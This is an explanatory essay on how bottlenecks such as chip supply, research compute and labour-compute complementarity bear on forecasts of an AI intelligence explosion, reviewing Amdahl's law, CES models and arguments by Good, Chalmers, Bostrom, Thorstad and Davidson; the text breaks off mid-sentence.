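# Bottlenecks on technological change and the case for an intelligence explosion

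## What bottlenecks are and what the intelligence explosion argument claims

A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the output of a whole process, so improving the other parts yields little until someone relieves it. Engineers and economists have long used the idea to explain why a striking invention can take decades to have much effect. It also bears on the forecast of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems able to build better AI systems would set off a runaway cycle of improvement. AI companies already have some version of this cycle, using their own models to help build the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report that followed a workshop including researchers from those companies. Whether the cycle runs away depends a good deal on which inputs are scarce.

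Suppose, in round numbers, that a company needs ten years to bring a new drug to market, with five years of design and analysis at a computer and five years of trials in patients. If new software makes the computer work a hundred times faster, that work takes about 18 days instead of five years. The trials still take five years, so the drug arrives after about five years and 18 days, slightly less than twice as fast as before.

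### Amdahl's law

The general rule takes three lines to derive. Let the whole job last one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time which goes to work that can speed up, by a factor s. The untouched work still takes 1 − p. The rest now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s goes to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

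| Share that speeds up (p) | That share runs 10 times faster | That share runs 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

The top row matches a guess about aviation in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025). If AI can address perhaps 30% of what slows the development of a new aircraft, even perfect AI would make development about 1.4 times as fast, because people would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators.

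The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) wrote no equation. The question at the time was whether to build computers from many processors working in parallel. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were "housekeeping", which had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Extra processors could therefore raise the total speed at most five to seven times. The formula 1/(1 − p) gives the same limit when the share of work that stays slow, 1 − p, is between a seventh and a fifth.

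The law limits speed but doesn't imply a halt. The drug company in the example can keep producing drugs at nearly twice its old rate indefinitely. The slow part of a process can also speed up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) used optimistic scenarios to set maximum speed-ups of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and about 25 times for physical ones. If a project divided its time equally between the two, the whole project would be 40 times faster by the same arithmetic, which is much closer to the physical figure than the cognitive one. The paper then used a survey to gather views on which practical obstacles would keep real projects below those maxima.

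*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed division between the two parts of the work among the formula's assumptions, but in a long process that division, and therefore p, changes. If tools take over most of what was slow and p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the limit rises from 10 to 100. Amdahl conceded that engineers had overcome such obstacles one after another, even though nobody could foresee how they would overcome the next. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to work that people do with AI, also presents a counterpoint known as Gustafson's law, which holds that extra capacity may not finish a fixed problem sooner but lets people tackle more problems in the same time.

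Much of the dispute about automating AI research is about how p will change. Toner and colleagues describe an "Amdahl's law model", in which AI takes over coding and running experiments but not tasks such as devising new research programmes, and progress stays manageable. In their "expanding pie" model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and human researchers find themselves doing it. In the explosive model, the automated share keeps rising, and the boost to research grows from 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, because faster progress soon enables AI to do the work that was hard to automate. In a "fizzle" version, the automated share rises in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next. The workshop's discouraging finding was that early evidence may not distinguish between these views, because a lack of bottlenecks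 so far could mean either that there are none or that they will appear later.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

A classic source for the intelligence explosion argument is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

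Good's reasoning establishes that a better machine would come, but not how much better it would be or when it would arrive. Suppose each machine is twice as capable as the one that designed it, and the first redesign takes two years. If every later redesign takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), so in theory an endless succession of machines could be built within that time. If every redesign takes two years, capability doubles steadily and reaches 32 times its starting level after a decade. If every redesign takes twice as long as the last, four doublings take thirty years. Machines design better machines in all three cases, but only the first is an explosion. Good therefore also needs the premise that better designers produce better designs quickly enough for the gains to compound. *Speculations* mentions that the first machine would cost a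 great deal, that funders might want to see it work before paying for it, and that a machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", but it doesn't discuss how long a redesign takes. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the argument on this point.

The length of the delay depends on which part of the system AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put the main delay for better software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Better chip designs take many months to reach factories and to be produced in large numbers. New chip factories take years to build. This is why most of the debate concerns a *software* intelligence explosion, which would run on better algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. Even there, adding workers cannot remove some delays. Trammell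 (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

Doubling times also show the difference between growth that accelerates and growth that is merely fast, which writers often blur. Suppose automation cuts the doubling time of some measure of AI capability from a year to a month, and it stays there. Capability then doubles twelve times in a year, a gain of roughly 4,000-fold, with no acceleration after the initial jump. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, would not count this as an intelligence explosion. The definition there requires AI progress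 to keep raising the growth rate while chips and human researchers are held fixed, and it excludes a temporary rise or a settling at some constant rate. Davidson and colleagues use the term more loosely and would allow an explosion that was very fast without accelerating. The stricter sense is more useful because it isolates the feedback that Good had in mind. However, a bottleneck that capped AI research at ten times its present speed would rule out an explosion in the strict sense and could still allow a decade of progress in about a year.

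### What can be scarce

Some bottlenecks are physical inputs. Models train and run on processors called chips, and chip factories take years to build, which limits how fast the supply of chips can grow. Chips also need energy, in the form of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the power capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Data, which is physical only in a loose sense, means the examples from which models learn. Toner and colleagues point to "last-mile" data, the records of how a particular kind of work gets done, which AI companies can collect much more easily on their own research than on other industries. Research compute is the computing capacity for testing ideas. A laboratory with a hundred promising ideas but only enough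 chips for ten experiments has to choose which ideas to test.

Other bottlenecks arise when people try to use a technology that already works. Deployment means putting the technology into service. Airlines, for example, would have to replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars to benefit from a better aircraft. Skills are what people must learn before they can use the technology. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that training a scientist to independence takes years. Interoperability is a new system's ability to work with existing ones. Toner and colleagues mention that AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, which some observers blamed on poor software tools around the models rather than the models themselves. Organisational capacity is an institution's ability to absorb more output. Blekhman says journals now need months just to find willing reviewers,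 so a laboratory that writes papers faster mostly adds to the backlog awaiting review.

Elapsed time fits neither group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI researchers wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. More chips let them run more experiments at once, but Trammell points out that a computation that depends on the result of an earlier one still has to wait for it. Faster chips would shorten that wait.

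### Three uses of compute

AI developers use compute, or computing capacity, in three ways. They use training compute to make a model and inference compute to run it, whether for a paying customer or as an automated researcher inside the company. They use research compute for experiments that show which ideas are worth building into a model.

Final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development (R&D) compute, at least at the AI companies with usable figures. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) attribute 9.6% of that R&D spending to the final runs that produced released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they get 22.6% and 12.3%. Most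 of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. By 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between R&D and inference.

Authors use "compute bottleneck" for shortages of different kinds of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is about research compute, specifically the worry that automated researchers would run out of chips for experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask what happens to AI capabilities if training compute grows more slowly. In Tadepalli's model, the term refers to the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and the paper states that it does not cover how a shortage of training or experimental compute could prevent an explosion. Evidence that one of these shortages would not prevent an explosion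 does not settle whether the other two would. The amount of compute used for each purpose may also differ a lot. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company that has automated much of its research would use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

### Complements and substitutes

A scarce input matters less when something else can replace it. Two inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other. For example, a bakery with one oven gains almost nothing from a tenth baker. Inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as when a bakery replaces hand-kneading with a machine.

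The two inputs to a software intelligence explosion are research labour (thinking and coding, by people or AI) and research compute. Sceptics, as Forethought presents their case, argue that because machine learning researchers have to run experiments to know what works, past some point extra researchers would just be waiting for the same chips. The reply is that able researchers need less experimentation, because they design better tests, learn from smaller ones and stop failures early.

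Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and with compute fixed, adding labour cannot raise the speed of research past a ceiling. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. Amdahl's law corresponds to a σ of 0.5. The ceiling may be far above the present pace, so complementarity alone does not rule out a long burst of rapid progress. But the burst eventually slows, because ideas get harder to find and a laboratory already working at its maximum speed cannot speed up to compensate.

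### Limits on AI research and limits on AI's effects

Retraining pilots, replacing fleets and finding peer reviewers can all delay a capable AI's effects on the world, but they don't delay work on the next AI model, which happens in code and in data centres. The company that builds a model is also its first user, often before release. Holding up AI in medicine for ten years would not by itself slow the search for better training algorithms. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation to the effect that adoption is slow in medicine and law, but that automating AI research is "enough" to start the feedback.

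The same quotation includes a separate claim, with weaker support, that automated researchers would quickly solve whatever still blocked automation elsewhere. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about this claim. Some found it self-evident that an AI good enough to do AI research would do well at most other things. Others expected such an AI to need costly new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it was much use in fields such as materials science or manufacturing. In their view, a company could fully automate its own research while the wider economy changed little for some time.

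Slow adoption can still slow research, because customers' payments help to buy chips. This matters for an intelligence explosion that needs ever more hardware, but much less for one that runs on the chips a company already has.

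## Philosophical arguments from bottlenecks and the replies

Good's argument depends on better designers producing better designs quickly enough for the gains to compound. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion have never properly supported this assumption. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he doubts that such rapid growth would follow.

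That growth would have to be very large. Some advocates expect machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people, and the philosopher David Chalmers has considered a machine that exceeds the smartest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Exponential growth could take a long time to reach such levels. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and still takes 20 years with a doubling every two years. Most advocates have therefore assumed *hyperbolic* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

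### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad argues that a single unrelieved bottleneck slows the whole process of self-improvement, for the same reason as in Amdahl's law. He points out that researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time. If these methods are already near the best possible performance, there is little more speed to gain. Improving hardware means mining materials, building factories, making equipment, and generating and distributing energy. People may well speed up all of these, but he finds it implausible that every one could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

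He calls the hypothesis "extraordinary", meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. He therefore thinks that advocates carry the burden of proof, and that people should give the hypothesis little credence until advocates produce strong evidence. He doesn't claim to prove that an explosion is impossible.

One reader disputed this starting point in a comment under *Summary*, a forum post condensing Thorstad's paper. The reader argued that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, so expecting the pattern roughly to continue isn't extraordinary. But the pattern has not held recently, as world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Thorstad seems right about the burden of proof for a thousandfold gain in a year or two. The burden is lighter for the more modest claim that automation could make AI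 research several times faster for a while. Anyone who claims that a particular bottleneck would prevent even that also needs evidence.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers tried to supply the premise that Good left out. His *proportionality thesis* holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every AI can design a successor 10% more capable than itself, the gains compound, and capability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

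To support the thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small difference in their design abilities led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run into bottlenecks. A sceptic can agree that the thesis held then but deny that it holds through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. The example is still doubtful if it is only about design ability, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

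These objections refute the example but don't show that the thesis is false. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his original article, Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument. He thinks the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and says he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

The reply also includes a parody of Good's argument, prompted by a remark from a teacher at one of Chalmers's talks. Suppose someone trains a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One reason to doubt this is that pupils' brains can absorb only so much, and better teaching doesn't remove that bottleneck. AI designers have an advantage because they can redesign the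 pupil, although they may still have to run it on the same chips.

Chalmers argues that even if there are no better algorithms left to find, faster and more numerous AI systems could still produce something close to an explosion. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But the Manhattan Project also had to build plants to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs. A being that thought a hundred million times faster could have finished the calculations almost at once, though it would still have had to wait for the plants to be built.

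### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the argument as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. For his fastest-growing example, Bostrom assumes that the system's contribution to its own design rises in proportion to its intelligence, and that recalcitrance *falls* as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Write I for the system's intelligence and c for the constant effort of its human developers, in suitable units. Then

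dI/dt = (c + I) × I

While the system contributes nothing, this reduces to dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth, and Bostrom sets the pace at one doubling every 18 months. Now start the clock when the system contributes as much as its developers do, so that I = c. The solution is

I / (I + c) = ½e^(ct)

The left side approaches 1 as intelligence grows without limit. The right side reaches 1 when e^(ct) equals 2, which happens at 18 months at the pace already chosen. Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and is infinite at month 18. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, he calls a transition that takes months or years a "moderate" takeoff and one that takes minutes to days a "fast" takeoff.

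The dramatic growth in Bostrom's example comes almost entirely from the assumption about recalcitrance. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) showed that growth is only exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and only linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The table applies these alternatives to Bostrom's example, with the same starting speed in every row.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
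|---|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| rises in proportion | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | about 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes between seven and sixteen months in every row, so we could not tell from a burst of rapid progress alone which assumption is true.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall because he thought computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean they had become easier to improve. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because chip companies needed vastly more research to sustain their progress. He also denies that hardware capacity measures intelligence. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became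 33 million times more intelligent. He notes that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields.

The objection about effort is strong, but the one about performance depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so recalcitrance can rise on one scale and fall on another over the same history. Thorstad could fairly answer that the burden of choosing a unit falls on advocates, since they are making the forecast.

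Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might build a computer emulation of a human brain and then find quick ways to simplify it, or an AI might improve by learning the contents of the Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

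### How hyperbolic growth can end

Thorstad uses population growth to show why nobody should extend a hyperbolic curve indefinitely. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued. On the simplest hyperbolic curve, the population doubles each time half the remaining time before 2026 passes. Starting from about 3 billion in 1960, it would have reached 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2009. The actual figures were about 5.6 billion and 6.9 billion, and by 2026 the population was a little over 8 billion.

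The forecast was therefore nearly right for one more doubling and badly wrong after that. Population growth slowed because birth rates fell as countries grew richer, not because people ran out of food or space. Extra wealth stopped producing extra people, which broke the feedback behind the acceleration. A similar break in AI progress would require some link in the cycle to fail, for example if better AI stopped producing more useful research. The population case shows that such breaks can happen well before any physical limit, but we can't infer from it whether AI will double once or ten times first.

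### Slowing or halting

Thorstad's wording becomes stronger as the paper goes on. He concludes his discussion of bottlenecks by saying that self-improvement "will slow" if some of them remain. When he sums up a few pages later, he writes that a single bottleneck "would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion", and in his closing section he says bottlenecks are likely to leave growth "stalled". The working paper (Thorstad 2022) has the same shift from slowing to halting, although he toned down other claims before publication. He called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the working paper's abstract but "undersupported" in the published one.

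His premises support the claim that progress would slow. Factories and power stations take time to build, which delays progress until they are ready. Amdahl's law limits the speed of progress but does not stop it. "Halt" is defensible only if an explosion means progress that keeps accelerating, since a permanent limit on speed would end the acceleration.

The size of the gains before that point matters more than the choice of verb, but Thorstad doesn't estimate it. Even if research could speed up at most tenfold, a decade of progress could fit into about a year. If capability now doubles every year, that decade would bring ten doublings, or about the thousandfold gain that some advocates had in mind. If the later doublings were harder, and all ten together took five times as much work, the same gain would take about five years.

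Benthall is more specific about where the limits lie. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, and lists what a predicting system could improve. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect, its speed can't exceed what its hardware allows, and it can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without learning from evidence. The remaining option is better data, which it can only get by interacting with the world. He infers that a system that rewrites only its own code will soon need outside hardware and data. This is a useful account of what would become scarce, but it doesn't show that the scarcity would come soon, because a system may be far from perfect accuracy or from the full speed of its chips. Benthall himself says the argument isn't decisive.

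People also disagree about how much growth would matter. In the discussion under *Summary*, a reader asked why acceleration would need to last for more than a few days. Someone defending the paper answered that a short acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. On that view, a bottleneck that still allowed one or two orders of magnitude of growth might come too late to prevent the break.

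### Individual ability as one limit among many

The writer Magnus Vinding traces much of this disagreement to two models of progress. In the first, individual cognitive ability is by far the main constraint on technology and the economy. Machines that surpass people at enough mental tasks remove that constraint, and the economy might then start doubling in months or weeks. In the second, cognitive ability is only one constraint alongside energy, scientific instruments, factories and the other tools people use to make new tools. Machines could then surpass people at every mental task without moving growth far from its existing trend.

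Vinding favours the model with many constraints. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, so progress since then must have come mainly from tools and shared knowledge. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and data storage for decades, and they do a growing share of scientific and engineering work, yet economic growth has slowed.

The evidence about computers is weaker than it looks, because both models can explain it. Even if mental work is the main constraint, doing arithmetic a billion times faster will achieve little while the remaining mental work still needs people. Growth would take off only when machines could do that work too. Vinding considers a version of this reply in which a few skills, such as coding or strategic planning, matter most, and answers that the difficulty of producing hardware would still hold growth back. This is a reasonable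 point about the wider economy and about an explosion that needs more chips, but it has less force against a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses existing chips.

Vinding's model doesn't strictly rule out rapid economic growth either. One reader suggested that AI could relieve many constraints at once by running more mines and building more chip factories, even if individual chips became no more efficient. Neither model shows how fast AI could do this, which depends on construction and supply.

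### Research that grows faster than difficulty

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it. He also argues that even a small decline in productivity compounds over many rounds.

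The reader who questioned the burden of proof under *Summary* also replied that progress can still accelerate if research output grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 50% more research than the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a month. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the fifth takes less than 4. After ten doublings, the next one takes 58 times as much research as the first, but AI can do 1,024 times as much research in a month. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, the second would take 18 months and progress would slow.

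An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find, depending on how the two rates compare. But the example assumes that twice as much AI labour does twice as much research. If the extra researchers have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, research won't double, and the bottleneck objection still applies.

### One open route

Unlike Thorstad, who stresses that one bottleneck is enough to slow progress, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern emphasizes that success requires only one open route. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern argues that critics often show that one design won't work and conclude that the goal is out of reach. For example, a critic could have correctly shown that the Wright brothers would never fly like birds, but would have been wrong to infer that people would never fly. The Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several ways of producing material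 for a bomb, each with serious obstacles, and needed only one to work.

Both points are correct, but they apply to different arrangements of the same obstacles. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If all five also depend on a single step that has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 20%. Gwern accepts that such shared steps exist. For instance, selecting human embryos over many generations in a laboratory requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do that. By contrast, building a genome from scratch can use any of several competing methods.

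A convincing bottleneck argument therefore has to identify something that every route to progress needs. The difficulty of improving one search algorithm is a poor candidate, because researchers can work on another algorithm or on the training data. A shortage of chips for experiments is a better candidate, because most ways of improving AI involve testing ideas on chips.

### Room above the human level

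Another argument for a limit comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses a version by the writer Ramez Naam, which assumes that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level. Each AI would therefore design a successor less intelligent than itself.

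Gwern points out that the AI could do better than that by copying itself. The calculation also holds computing resources fixed. Theorems about complexity usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, but in practice an approximate answer to a typical case is often enough. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

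A limit on intelligence need not lie near the human level. Chalmers argues that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the best possible design for a mind. AI could also transform the world without infinite intelligence, and small advantages can have large effects. Gwern compares a leading chess program of 2016 with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Based on their ratings, the program should score about 94% in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

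These replies make it unlikely that mathematical limits alone would stop progress at the human level, but they are much less informative about its speed. One of Gwern's main answers to the problem of increasing difficulty is that a capable AI could use thousands or millions of times more computing power. Someone would have to manufacture those chips and supply the electricity, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could do either overnight.

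## Economic models in which research compute is fixed

If new chips take time to manufacture, an intelligence explosion would have to begin on existing ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI can do their work at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. The compute for experiments would stay the same, so each researcher would have perhaps a thousandth as much. Economists have a standard formula for what happens when one input grows this much and the other stays fixed.

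### The ceiling on research speed

The formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, meaning how fast algorithms improve. K is research compute and L is research labour, whether by people or AI. All three are relative to today, so each equals 1 now. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much compute matters at today's mix of inputs: 1% more compute raises the speed by α%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − α)%. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other, and converts to the elasticity of substitution by

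σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

A negative ρ therefore means the two inputs are complements, and a positive ρ means they are substitutes. At ρ = 0, where σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α).

The ceiling is the value Y approaches when K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, because it is 1 divided by a growing number. Only the compute term remains, so Y approaches α^(1/ρ). When ρ is −1, the formula reduces to 1/(α + (1 − α)/L), which is Amdahl's law with labour as the part that speeds up.

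The table gives the speed of research, as a multiple of today's, when compute and labour start with equal weight (α = 0.5).

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

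When the maximum speed of research is high, getting close to it can take a very large increase in labour. At ρ = −0.1, research could in theory run 1,024 times faster, but 100,000 times the labour makes it only 66 times faster.

Compute's weight, α, matters as much as the elasticity. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 411 if α is 0.3, 32 if it is 0.5 and about 6 if it is 0.7. Writers in this debate argue mostly about ρ and tend to assume that α is 0.5. Companies' spending gives a rough guide to α, because a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for all the rest, α would be two-thirds and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be about 8.

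### Epoch AI's objection

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Earlier work by the same researchers had concluded that such an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. They now think that research also needs data from experiments, and that the two are probably complements. They found no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used the value of about 0.7 that the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With σ that low, they say, the explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

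If σ is 0.7, then ρ is about −0.4. If α is also 0.5, the maximum speed is five or six times today's.

Epoch AI offers two other reasons to expect labour and compute to be complements. Of the software fields it examined, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three to four times a year. Scientists have also automated much of their programming without a dramatic acceleration in science. The first fact suggests that experiments matter but, as Epoch AI says, doesn't show whether labour could replace them. The second resembles Vinding's point about computers and has the same weakness, so it is little evidence about compute in particular. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low in quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research. It concludes only that an explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

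### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answered this objection in a 2025 note for Forethought. In some of his replies, he accepts the formula but argues that ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing.

One of these is about reorganisation. Estimates that cover longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a sudden influx of workers is of little use at first without more equipment, but firms later invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson argues that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. This would be true if reorganising mainly requires thought. But if a laboratory has to run experiments to find out which research methods need fewer of them, the same bottleneck slows the reorganisation too.

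Another reply is that AI researchers would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous, whereas the economic estimates only measure the effect of adding workers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, that gain alone would reach the ceiling. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and L in the formula can already stand for any amount of thinking of any quality, so smarter researchers would raise the ceiling only if they reduced the need for experiments.

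Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, which would rule out any ρ below −0.3, and has some doubts about any ceiling below 30. He reached this view partly by talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. His view is reasonable, but it is an intuition about the quantity that the formula was supposed to predict. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

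His remaining replies dispute the formula. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises output by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 40% if it is −0.2. Factory data could hardly distinguish these two values, yet they imply ceilings of 6 and 32. This objection makes Epoch AI's number less reliable but doesn't support a higher one, since substitution could also become harder as the ratio becomes more extreme.

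Davidson also objects that the CES function describes a "weakest link" process, in which one stalled input stalls everything. He thinks AI research may have several routes to progress, including extrapolating from small experiments, building better software tools around existing models and having models generate their own training data. Researchers would take whichever route needed the least compute, so the bottleneck objection would hold only if compute limited every route. Gwern's argument about open routes is the same and has the same weakness, because nobody knows how much progress the routes that need little compute would allow.

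Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range compute would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table doesn't quite support the second claim, because with just 1,000 times the labour, research at ρ = −0.2 is only a third as fast as at ρ = 0.

### When progress keeps accelerating

A ceiling limits the speed of research at any one moment. It doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, because better algorithms change what the same inputs can do later. As *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out, the CES function has to sit inside an equation for growth over time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

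dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. F is research effort, given by the CES function, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect later ones. With constant effort, algorithms improve by the same percentage every year if φ is 1, and by a falling percentage if φ is below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work.

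Once AI can fully replace human researchers, labour becomes

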